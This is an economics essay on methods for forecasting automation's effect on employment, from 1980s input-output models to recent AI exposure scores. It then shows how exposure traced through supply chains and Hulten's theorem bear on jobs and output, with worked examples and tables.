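In 1981, Peter Fleissner and colleagues in Austria published the first attempt to estimate the effects of microelectronics with an input-output model. Leontief called it the best model available for projecting American conditions in 1990. In *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987) compared it with Leontief's later work with Duchin. The Austrians used a static model, in which investment did not follow from the growth of output, and divided workers by sex and four levels of education instead of by occupation. But they estimated final demand statistically and linked it to population, whereas Leontief and Duchin took it from outside the model.

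In *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change*, Thomas McCurdy, an economist at Queen's University, combined features of both for Canada. His model had 39 industries and 80 occupations, and he ran it three ways for each year: without microelectronics, with microelectronics but the same level of demand, and with microelectronics after every displaced worker had found a new job. He estimated that the technology would displace 5 to 6 percent of the workers required in 1990. If they all found other jobs, GDP would be 7.3 percent higher than without the technology.

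McCurdy also tested how much the baseline mattered. These are his unemployment rates for 1990:

| Baseline | Without microelectronics | Displaced workers stay unemployed | Displaced workers find jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology frozen at 1979 | 3.1% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Past trends continue and include microelectronics | 9.7% | 12.9% | 9.2% |
| Past trends continue and microelectronics adds to them | 12.2% | 15.4% | 11.7% |

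The choice of baseline changes the forecast unemployment rate by as much as nine points, but the effect of displacement is between 3.2 and 3.6 points in every row. This kind of model therefore seems much better at estimating the difference a technology makes than at predicting the level of employment. Canadian unemployment was about 8 percent in 1990. McCurdy had warned that he did not design the model to predict levels, and a business cycle can easily change the rate by more than the technology does.

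The revised version, *Employment, Income and Occupational Effects of Computer-Based Automation in Canada* (McCurdy 1987), extended the forecast to 1995 for the Economic Council of Canada, a federal advisory body. McCurdy estimated that computer-based automation would displace 350,000 workers, or 3.9 percent of the employment projected for that year in the industries covered. If firms adopted the technology much faster, it would displace 857,000, or 9.5 percent. This time he called the frozen baseline "clearly unrealistic." It gave an unemployment rate of 2.0 percent in 1995, before any effect of automation, compared with 10.7 percent if past trends continued.

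Newer studies apply similar methods to digital technology in general. Eder, Koller and Mahlberg (2021), in *Economy 4.0*, report a German scenario by Marc Ingo Wolter and colleagues in which digitalization creates 3.23 million jobs and destroys 3.80 million, a net loss of 0.57 million, or 1.3 percent. GDP is 3.3 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Another German study, by Kurt Vogler-Ludwig, found a net gain of 0.25 million jobs. For Austria, Eder and colleagues estimated that employment would fall by 0.80 to 4.81 percent over ten years, depending on how much productivity rose and what wages workers negotiated. Their baseline again held technology constant, at its 2015 level.

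Scenarios for AI now follow the same pattern. *KI verändert den Arbeitsmarkt* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a scenario for Germany in which about 790,000 jobs appear and as many disappear within 15 years. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) expect AI to affect highly skilled jobs more than earlier software did.

The net figures in such studies are hard to check, even after the forecast date has passed. A loss of 1.3 percent is the difference between an economy with the technology and one without it, and statisticians can count jobs in only one of them. Forecasts for individual occupations are easier to check, as the example of farm workers showed.

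### When demand does not respond to price

Ayres and colleagues found the same weakness in the Austrian and American models, in which automation lowered costs but lower costs did not lead buyers to purchase more. The Hunts also objected that Leontief and Duchin had assumed a revolution in how offices worked while leaving final demand almost unchanged.

Suppose the labor embodied in a coat falls from twenty hours to ten. If people buy the same number of coats, total hours of work fall by half. If the price also halves, the change in hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 41 percent more coats, and total hours fall by 29 percent. At an elasticity of one, they buy twice as many coats, and total hours stay the same. Above one, total hours increase.

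Halving the price is a generous assumption, since the cost of a coat includes more than wages. Eder and colleagues also note that firms with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. But if the owners spend that profit, they still create work in other industries. McCurdy's model covered part of this effect, because higher productivity raised wages and profits, which raised demand. He did not use changes in relative prices to predict how the economy would adjust.

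Assuming fixed demand is therefore more reasonable for some goods than for others. Leontief argued that people can't eat much more than they already do or wear much more clothing, and the history of farming supports his claim about food. The share of American workers in farming fell from 25–30 percent to 2–3 percent in about fifty years, according to Conversable Economist. Cheaper food did not create nearly enough demand to keep those workers on farms. Office work, however, grew for a long time because cheaper documents led people to produce more of them.

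The missing demand response is a serious problem for forecasting jobs but a much smaller one for forecasting when people will stop being necessary. Embodied labor is measured per coat, so selling more coats doesn't change it. Once it reaches zero, extra demand for coats won't create work in their value chain. Prices still matter indirectly, since they affect which machines and materials firms choose.

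### Accounting errors and wrong guesses

Some of the errors come from the accounting method itself. Input-output tables don't show how buyers respond to prices, so forecasters have to get that information elsewhere. Industry averages also make a new technology hard to detect at first. Ayres and colleagues warned that a technology could transform a few factories while its effect on the whole industry stayed within the model's margin of error. Leontief and Duchin forecast employment in 2000 using tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977, the newest of which was 23 years old by then.

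Input-output forecasts don't have to hold all technology except computers constant. McCurdy used the same kind of accounts but let past trends in productivity and material use continue. The Hunts recommended that Leontief and Duchin do something similar, and thought that even a simple extrapolation of past employment trends would have been a better baseline.

The remaining errors came from judgments about machines, and these could be very large. The word-processing estimates available to Leontief and Duchin imply anything from a 14 percent to a 56 percent cut in typists' hours. For robots, Ayres and colleagues cite engineering estimates that those of about 1982 could operate between 9 and 16 percent of American metal-cutting machine tools, and that the more capable ones expected by the end of the decade could operate 47 percent. An industry survey similarly estimated that the two generations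 of robots could replace 14 and 40 percent of machine operators. Engineers and firms roughly agreed about what robots could do, but their estimates did not show how soon factories would buy them.

Ayres and colleagues still considered input-output analysis a powerful approach for estimating changes in employment, education and occupations, if researchers also used other methods. The Hunts also considered Leontief and Duchin's work a significant advance, partly because it stated its assumptions openly enough for others to dispute them. But the Hunts worried that the elegance of the results would make readers think the model had produced the predictions, when in their words "it is the assumptions that drive the model."

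The dates in these forecasts depended especially on the forecasters' assumptions. McCurdy calculated that, if all the new equipment were imported, displacement by 1990 would be 6.2 percent at the pace he extrapolated from past data and 17.5 percent if firms fully adopted the technology by that year. Leontief and Duchin likewise chose their figure of 70 percent of typists by 1990. The input-output tables could trace the consequences through every industry, but they contained no evidence about whether 1990 was the right year.

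## What do task-based exposure measures measure?

When Leontief and Duchin estimated how much time a word processor would save a typist, the figures in their sources differed by a factor of four. Economists now make such estimates more systematically by asking the same question about every task in every occupation. The result is an exposure score, usually between zero and one, for each of several hundred occupations. Recent sets of scores mostly rank the same occupations as most exposed to AI, but differ in how exposed they rate those occupations. The scores have a mixed record of predicting who loses work.

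### From a list of tasks to a score for an industry

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. To judge each task, some researchers have asked AI experts, workers or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Others have compared task descriptions with patent text, or counted how often people bring a task to a chatbot.

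The last step is to average the ratings over each worker's tasks, and then over the factory's workers. Suppose a bookkeeper at a coat factory spends 50 percent of her time entering invoices, 30 percent reconciling accounts and 20 percent collecting paper slips from the workshop. A rater gives invoice entry a 1 because a chatbot could speed it up greatly, reconciliation a ½ because the chatbot would first need a connection to the factory's software, and slip collection a 0. The bookkeeper's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. If bookkeepers make up 10 percent of the factory's workers and the rest are sewing machine operators with a score of 0.05, the factory's score is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.11.

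O*NET doesn't record how long each task takes, so researchers improvise. Some count the core tasks of an occupation more heavily than the supplemental ones, some count all tasks equally, and Mouchel and colleagues estimate time from workers' answers about how often they do each task. The choice seems to matter little. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), three other weightings gave scores for office and professional occupations that correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a version that counted core tasks double. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.)

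### Experts, patents and language models

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2017) asked machine-learning experts to label a selection of whole occupations as automatable or not within a couple of decades, then trained a program on those labels to classify the rest. Their estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk became the best-known number in the field. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object in their literature review, *AI and jobs*, that nobody knows how accurate the program was. Frey and Osborne also assumed that creative and social work would be hard to automate, and language models have since made that look doubtful.

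Edward Felten and colleagues rated abilities instead of tasks. Experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, assessed AI's progress in applications such as image recognition. Online crowd workers then judged how closely each application related to human abilities such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. O*NET supplied ratings of how important each ability is in each job. A high score means AI is advancing in the abilities a job uses, which might either help or replace the worker.

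Michael Webb (2020) used patent text instead of raters to measure exposure. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents, and scored each O*NET task by how far its description overlapped with those pairs. Other researchers can easily check the matches. But the scores reflect many patented inventions that never reach the market and miss many AI systems that have no patent.

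The scores that most later work relies on come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, a team led from OpenAI. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. They used three main labels:

- E0: it would not.
- E1: it would, with the language model alone.
- E2: it would, but only with additional software built around the model.

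They tagged tasks that also needed image recognition separately, as E3, but gave them the same weight as E2. An occupation's score is

exposure = (share of tasks labeled E1) + ½ × (share of tasks labeled E2)

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, and that 19 percent had at least half exposed.

No evidence supports the ½ over any other fraction. It is a decision about how much credit to give for software that nobody had built yet, and GPT-4 had put 41 percent of all tasks in that category. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of Americans in occupations that score above 0.5, using both GPT-4's ratings and newer ratings by seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run:

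| Weight on tasks that need extra software | Exposed workers, GPT-4's ratings (millions) | Exposed workers, newer ratings (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The newer raters classify more work as something AI can already speed up by itself, and less as something it could speed up only with software that might exist later. Whether they find more exposure overall than GPT-4 did depends on the weight given to the second category.

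### Counting what people do with AI

Usage-based measures rely on records of AI use instead of raters' opinions. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts anonymized conversations with its Claude models by the O*NET task they most resemble. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex each task was, how much Claude did on its own, and whether it succeeded. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations at a higher rate, labeled what each one produced, and added a survey of users.

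Two of the company's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, have turned such data into a score. A task scores above zero only if users bring it to Claude at least 100 times in the sample and Eloundou's team rated it ½ or higher. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, and score higher if people mostly hand them over to Claude than if they work on them with Claude. The measure therefore depends partly on the earlier ratings, so if GPT-4 judged in 2023 that a language model could not help with a task, the task scores zero however many people now use Claude for it. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched score above zero.

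The users are also an unrepresentative sample of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of US jobs but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and generate 0.7 percent of conversations. Low use of Claude may mean that AI can't do the work, that the workers use something else, or that they have no access.

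All these scores describe American jobs, and most apply only to AI. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for 124 economies. A task counts as exposed if any available technology, from simple rule-based software to robots, could feasibly take over a meaningful share of its labor in that country. The exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43 percent of the ratings changed from exposed to unexposed when they were based on local conditions instead of American ones. These differences matter for value chains that cross borders, such as that of a coat whose wool, cloth and sewing come from three countries.

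Garg and colleagues checked the ratings against surveys of firms. In 11 of 12 countries, local ratings were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. Adding local ratings to fixed scores and measures of AI readiness improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. The AI test is more convincing, because the first test compared local ratings with scores that can't vary by country, which are easy to outperform.

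Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) presents an exposure index for robots. It estimates that current robots can do three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and language models could do or speed up tasks that take about 80 percent of working time. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of tasks.

### One job, two scores

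Court reporters, who make the written record of a trial, score 0.96 on the Eloundou measure, one of the highest scores of any job. Mouchel and colleagues give them 0.21, though both measures use O*NET's tasks and the same test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

The scores differ because the raters had different information and instructions. GPT-4 received little more than the job title and the task. The newer models also received recent news and research about AI, and survey data on working conditions. Their instructions were to break each task into parts and base the label on the slowest part. They also had to assume an AI assistant that could use a browser and office software but had no physical sensors, which seems to exclude a system that listens in a courtroom. Mouchel and colleagues then gave most weight to the models whose ratings best matched actual use of Claude. Speech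 recognition might well do much of a court reporter's work, so the lower score isn't obviously the better one. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Differences between the older families are larger. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put them on a common list of occupations and compared them with wages:

| Measure | Source of the judgment | Correlation with wages | Two of the five most exposed occupations |
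|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts, then a trained program | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, telemarketers |
| Felten and others | Experts and crowd workers | 0.54 | Genetic counselors, actuaries |
| Webb | Patent titles | 0.27 | Astronomers, water treatment plant operators |
| Eloundou and others | People and GPT-4 | 0.42 | Translators, writers |

A forecaster who used Frey and Osborne's scores would expect low-paid workers to lose the most, while one who used Felten's would expect the opposite.

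Recent measures agree much better. Felten's score and one built for language models correlate at 0.83 in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026). *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports that scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which rates its own international list of occupations, also correlate highly with Eloundou's after conversion. But much of this agreement may come from separating desk work from manual work in much the same way, and the measures agree much less about the desk work itself. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a new score correlates with Eloundou's at 0.91 to 0.92 overall, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 after the removal of tasks that AI could not physically do.

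Even with the same rubric, different models can give different exposure levels. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) apply Eloundou's rubric. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. A stricter rubric may reduce the disagreement. Three models using the one in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave averages of 29, 29 and 33 out of 100. Neither result shows which level is right. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) criticizes such ratings as a black box because nobody can see how the rater got from the rubric to the number.

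### Do exposed occupations lose jobs?

A 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics took the occupations that well-known works on automation had named as vulnerable, and examined their employment since 1999 and the Bureau's projections to 2029. It found little sign that job losses in these occupations had sped up or would do so. One reason was that growing demand often outweighed the labor that machines saved. Another was that writers had counted whole occupations when a technology suited only part of them. Some had listed three million truck drivers as at risk from self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and not all of those drove long highway routes. One weakness of the study is that it relies on the Bureau's projections, which Frey and Osborne had argued lag behind technology. It also predates ChatGPT.

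*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the most discussed evidence since then, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to other occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks itself instead of assisting workers. In a February 2026 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged that the declines before 2024 probably had more to do with the wider economy, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. Equitable Growth also cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no effect of language models on US employment or wages.

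Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue against AI as the cause in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They found from unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The risk rose along with interest rates, and once they allowed for that, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. The records cover only broad occupational groups and leave out most first-time job seekers, so the researchers also studied LinkedIn profiles. These show that graduates from 2021 onward were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT.

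These studies provide little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, since the payroll and insurance records end in September and October 2025. Newer evidence is less formal. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted interviews at 58 firms that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but less hiring. That fits the payroll result, though the firms are all Anthropic's customers.

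The choice of score also affects the answer. Yin and Ogut changed only the chatbot data behind the exposure score in an employment study, and the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9 across platforms and releases. The effect estimated from enterprise use of Claude had the opposite sign from the one estimated from consumer use. When they reweighted the users to resemble the workforce, the effect based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93 percent and the one based on Microsoft's Copilot by 42 percent. Lund and colleagues report that when Frank's group combined five older scores, the combination explained about 30 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, while no single score predicted it well.

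### Average exposure and its concentration

An occupation's average exposure does not show how that exposure is spread across its tasks. Suppose two clerks each have four tasks. A new technology improves all of the first clerk's tasks a little, so each task has an exposure of 0.25. It fully automates one of the second clerk's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, so the exposures are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both clerks average 0.25, but the second clerk can spend the time saved on the other three tasks.

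Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tested whether this matters over nearly two centuries of American history. They had a language model with web search describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They then counted a task as exposed to a patent when the two texts were unusually similar. For an occupation with n tasks and exposures e₁ to eₙ, they calculated

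average exposure: m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

concentration: c = [(e₁ − m)² + (e₂ − m)² + … + (eₙ − m)²] / n

For the clerk whose exposure is even, c is 0, and for the other it is 0.1875.

Over a decade, employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher. Among occupations with the same average exposure, it grew 6 to 7 points more in those whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. Firms may direct inventions at occupations where workers are scarce, so Schmidt and colleagues also used earlier breakthroughs in other fields to predict patents, and got similar results.

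They explain that workers move their time to the tasks machines have not taken, and that the occupation as a whole becomes more productive, which can raise demand for it. Their example of a technology that covered nearly all of an occupation's tasks is the automatic telephone exchange, which sharply cut demand for operators. Software that files an economist's expense reports covers one small task and might even increase demand for economists.

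The effects are real but predict employment growth only modestly, because growth varies between occupations by about 75 points a decade. They are weak for 1880 to 1920, when census definitions of occupations were unstable. The method compares occupations with each other, so it can't show whether technology raised or lowered total employment.

The link between exposure and employment also varied by type of task. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout the period studied. Exposure of mental tasks was associated with job gains until the 1960s and losses afterward, while exposure of interpersonal tasks had no consistent link with employment. Using the same model, Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to shift demand toward occupations with less education, lower pay and more men, reversing the twentieth century's trend.

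Their formulas count every task equally, which is a flaw. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the aleximas Substack, compares a management consultant, whose job combines seven or eight different tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. Language-model exposure scores are far higher for the consultant, although a reliable self-driving truck could eliminate the driver's job entirely. If a list gives the driver fifteen tasks and only one is driving, the unweighted formulas would show a low average and high concentration, which would make the job look safe. Weighting tasks by time would correct this.

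### What the scores leave out

Every exposure score takes today's list of tasks as given. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that important technologies usually change the whole process, so some tasks disappear without any machine doing them. The firms interviewed for *Working with AI* often found AI most valuable when they reorganized jobs around it, and ratings of the old tasks cannot capture the value of that reorganization.

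An exposure score for one occupation or industry leaves out the labor at its suppliers. It also doesn't account for the order in which people do tasks, which can determine whether automating them is profitable. The scores leave out cost and how quickly firms adopt a technology, too. Robots, for example, can do more tasks than they can do cheaply.

Defenders of exposure scores reply that nobody designed them to forecast job losses. Eloundou's team defined exposure as time saved, whether the technology replaces the worker or assists her. They also warned that if task lists describe most jobs poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated." The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) treats the scores as a guide to what technology could affect, not as a prediction of employment. On this view, the scores are useful for deciding which occupations to study or support first, especially since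 no government yet collects detailed data on how workers use AI.

This is a fairly convincing defense of rankings. Mouchel and colleagues' final ranking of occupations correlates at 0.92 with the ranking from GPT-4's ratings, as long as tasks that need extra software get a weight of at least one half. If those tasks get zero weight, the correlation falls to 0.54.

But calculating remaining embodied labor requires the number of hours that machines would remove at each stage, not just a ranking. The bookkeeper's score of 0.65 doesn't give that number, because the rubric only records whether AI would at least halve the time a task takes. The 80 percent of her work that AI can speed up might shrink by half or disappear. Even if the factory bought all the necessary software and the ratings were right, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of her hours would remain.

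## What changes when exposure is traced through the whole chain?

Remaining embodied labor is the hours of work a product would still require after automation. Calculating it requires each industry's exposure as well as the input-output table. A product's exposure, traced through the whole chain, can be far from that of the industry that finishes it, but tracing does not change the average for the whole economy. Several studies have combined exposure estimates with input-output tables. Their forecasts mostly show new technology raising output but differ on jobs, largely because they use different assumptions about displaced workers.

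### Removing hours at every stage

Let eᵢ be the share of industry i's hours that machines would remove, so that (1 − eᵢ)lᵢ of its direct labor remains. The remaining embodied labor in a unit of product j, written ρⱼ, is then

ρⱼ = (1 − e₁)l₁L₁ⱼ + (1 − e₂)l₂L₂ⱼ + … + (1 − eₙ)lₙLₙⱼ

As before, Lᵢⱼ is the output that industry i must produce, directly and indirectly, for one unit of product j.

The finished good in the three-industry example embodies 0.519 hours of labor. Suppose machines could remove 80 percent of the hours at the last stage and 20 percent in the two industries that supply it.

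| Stage | Hours before | Share removed | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.095 | 20% | 0.076 |
| Machines | 0.124 | 20% | 0.099 |
| Last stage | 0.300 | 80% | 0.060 |
| Whole chain | 0.519 | 55% | 0.235 |

The chain loses 55 percent of its labor, less than the 80 percent that a score for the last stage alone would suggest. Suppliers' share of the labor rises from 42 percent to 74 percent.

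The 55 percent is an average of the exposure at each stage, with hours as the weights. If u is the suppliers' share of embodied labor, then

chain exposure = last-stage exposure + u × (supplier exposure − last-stage exposure)

Tracing therefore makes little difference if suppliers do little of the work, or if they are about as exposed as their customer. In the American job counts given earlier, the suppliers' share, u, is about 90 percent of the jobs behind a dollar spent on cars, but only 13 percent of those behind a dollar spent on education. With the same invented exposures of 80 and 20 percent, the whole chain would be 26 percent exposed for cars and 72 percent exposed for education.

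These figures assume that exposed hours disappear. Under the usual scores, hours also count as exposed if AI only halves them. In that case, the shares removed would be 40 and 10 percent, and the finished good would lose 27 percent of its labor. So even if every firm adopts the technology, the same scores are consistent with any cut between 27 and 55 percent.

The formula also keeps the input coefficients fixed, so it misses the labor behind the robots, software or electricity that replace workers. In *How innovation affects labor markets*, Korinek (2022) proposes that firms count this labor themselves by estimating an innovation's "direct" effect on their own workers and then its "vertical" effect on workers along their supply chains. His example is a fast-food chain whose robots replace 10 percent of its unskilled staff and require more engineers. After allowing for suppliers, competitors,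 customers and workers who move elsewhere, he finds that unskilled workers lose more than $200 million in pay and skilled workers gain more than $100 million.

### Why the economy-wide average does not change

In a closed economy, meaning one without foreign trade, the labor embodied in all final demand equals total employment. To prove it, let fⱼ be the final demand for product j. Industry i's total output, xᵢ, is the sum of what all the final products require from it:

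xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + Lᵢₙfₙ

*Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) uses this operation to work out how much output each category of final spending requires from every industry.

The labor embodied in all final demand is the sum of λⱼfⱼ over all products. Each λⱼ is a sum of terms lᵢLᵢⱼ, so the total contains one term lᵢLᵢⱼfⱼ for every pair of industry and product. Summing one industry's terms over all products gives lᵢxᵢ, the hours worked in that industry. Summing those hours over all industries gives total employment.

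The proof holds for any labor row, so it still applies when (1 − eᵢ)lᵢ replaces lᵢ. The remaining labor embodied in all final demand then equals the hours that remain in all industries. The share of labor that machines could remove from the economy is therefore the same whether the analyst groups hours by industry or by final product.

Suppose that buyers in the example economy want 1,000 finished goods and 300 units of materials for their own use.

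| Grouping | Hours | Share machines could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Materials industry | 157 | 20% |
| Machine industry | 139 | 20% |
| Finished-good industry | 300 | 80% |
| **All industries** | **596** | **50%** |
| Materials bought by final users | 77 | 20% |
| Finished goods bought by final users | 519 | 55% |
| **All final products** | **596** | **50%** |

A forecaster who wants only the total needs employment and exposure by industry, not the input-output table. Tracing exposure through the chain narrows the range of scores because every chain mixes the work of several industries. In the example, scores run from 20 to 80 percent for industries and from 20 to 55 percent for final products.

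With trade, the equality still holds for the world but not for any one country. If the country in the example imported its materials, each finished good would take 0.40 hours of work at home and 0.12 abroad. Machines could remove 65 percent of the hours at home and 20 percent of those abroad. The domestic figure would be right for the country's workers but too high for the goods its households buy. Real gaps may be larger, since exposure ratings for the same task differ widely between rich and poor countries.

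Tracing also matters when demand shifts. If buyers wanted another 1,000 finished goods, the finished-good industry would add 300 hours of work at 80 percent exposure, and its suppliers would add 219 hours. Counting both raises the economy's average exposure from 50 to 52 percent, while counting only the finished-good industry would put it at 60 percent. The average doesn't show how exposed the least exposed stage is, though, and that stage can limit the whole chain if its output is a complement to everything else.

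### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a similar result for output. According to Hulten's theorem, named for the economist Charles Hulten, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises the output of the whole economy by

percentage gain in total output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage gain in its productivity

An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP. Sales include what the industry sells to other firms, while GDP includes only final output, so the weights add up to more than one. In the example, if every hour earns the same wage and wages are the only income, sales of materials equal 34 percent of GDP, machines 27 percent and finished goods 87 percent.

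Suppose the materials industry learns to make 1 percent more with the same workers and inputs. The additional materials are worth 1 percent of its sales, or 0.34 percent of GDP. Households buy some, and machine builders and makers of the finished good buy the rest. In a competitive market every buyer values a ton of materials at its price, so the gain is the same whoever buys them. Recalculating the whole example confirms this, since the same final goods then take 0.34 percent fewer hours to produce. The materials industry employs only 26 percent of the workers, so its share of employment would have understated the gain.

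For small changes, the theorem already accounts for supply links. The same productivity gain has the same effect on GDP in two industries with equal sales, even if one sells to households and the other is five stages up the supply chain. If a technology saves only labor, the right weight is the industry's wage bill relative to GDP, because the technology saves nothing on purchased inputs.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI by multiplying the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by a total of 0.66 percent over a decade, as Lennox and Dixon report in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same theorem with a more optimistic reading of the evidence on individual tasks and estimated a gain of 0.68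 percent a year. The two estimates differ about tenfold because they use different inputs.

It is also a first-order approximation, so it becomes inaccurate for large changes. *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks* (Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, 2019) examines what happens when robots or software replace low-skilled workers. During the replacement, robot makers and their suppliers sell more relative to GDP, so their weights grow. The workers' wages fall at the same time, which makes it cheaper to keep them and slows the replacement. The replacement is slower still if the workers have few other jobs to go to.

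In the example economy, the last stage accounts for 50 percent of all hours before automation. Its weight falls to 20 percent after machines remove 80 percent of its hours and 20 percent of the hours in every other stage. Any further percentage cut in its hours then reduces total hours by much less than the original weight implies.

### Jobs and past productivity growth

Hulten's theorem is about output and assumes that displaced workers find other jobs, so it doesn't predict total hours of work. Remaining embodied labor isn't enough to predict them either, because they also depend on how much more people buy when prices fall, as with the cheaper coat. Researchers have to estimate that response from past data or assume its size.

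Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technology by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital that produce it. An industry's productivity figure depends on its own employment, so comparing the two directly would be circular. To avoid this, they used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries. They used the World Input-Output Database to link each industry to its direct and indirect suppliers and customers.

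These are their estimates of how productivity growth changed total employment each year, in log points (one log point is about 1 percent):

| Where the effect occurs | Change in total employment per year |
|---|---|
| In the industry that became more productive | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| Across the economy, as incomes and final demand rise | +0.30 |
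| Net effect | +0.48 |

The net gain over 37 years is about 18 log points. Anyone who looked only at the industries where productivity rose would have seen a loss. Customer industries hired more people because their inputs became cheaper or better. The effect on suppliers was too small to distinguish from zero.

Although employment rose, workers' share of income fell in the industries with faster productivity growth, and the rest of the economy did not make up the loss.

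Two features of the method limit what it can show about AI. Total factor productivity includes every kind of improvement, so Autor and Salomons could not tell whether automation has the same effects as other technology. The gain from final demand relies on a past pattern, in which 1 percent more real output in a country went with about 0.6 percent more employment in other industries. They estimated that pattern without controls for country or year, so part of it may come from countries whose workforce was growing anyway. The pattern would also weaken if the additional output took much less labor to produce.

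In a more recent study of digital technology, Bontadini and colleagues assembled data for 74 countries and 45 industries and ran their comparisons on 30 of the industries. They took each industry's exposure to nine families of technology, such as 3D printing and computer vision, from TechXposure, a database in which Prytkova and colleagues (2025) rated industries by how closely patent texts match descriptions of the industries. Bontadini and colleagues multiplied this rating by each country's earlier investment in computing equipment, reasoning that a country with few computers can't make much use of the technology.

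For manufacturing and services together, Bontadini and colleagues found no significant link between exposure to any of the nine technology families and growth in total employment from 2012 to 2019, partly because opposite effects canceled out. Industries more exposed to 3D printing needed fewer workers per unit of value added, but demand for what they helped to produce grew more. In manufacturing, exposure to e-commerce and computer vision was also associated with labor saving. In services, exposure to several technologies was associated with more jobs that depend on foreign buyers, most strongly for computer vision.

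The results for single technologies deserve caution. Nine families, four outcomes, two definitions of employment and three groups of industries give 216 estimates, and about eleven of them would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance if exposure had no effect. The estimates are also correlations, as Bontadini and colleagues point out, and the data end three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Models that keep employment constant

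Forecasts of AI's effects need a model because there is little past data to use. The most detailed models describe how prices and wages in every industry respond to a change in productivity. They can show who gains income and which jobs people move to, but they cannot show a fall in total employment because they take the number of workers as given.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, start with a simple multiplication for each industry in each country:

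productivity gain = gain on tasks that use AI × share of tasks exposed × rise in the share of firms using AI

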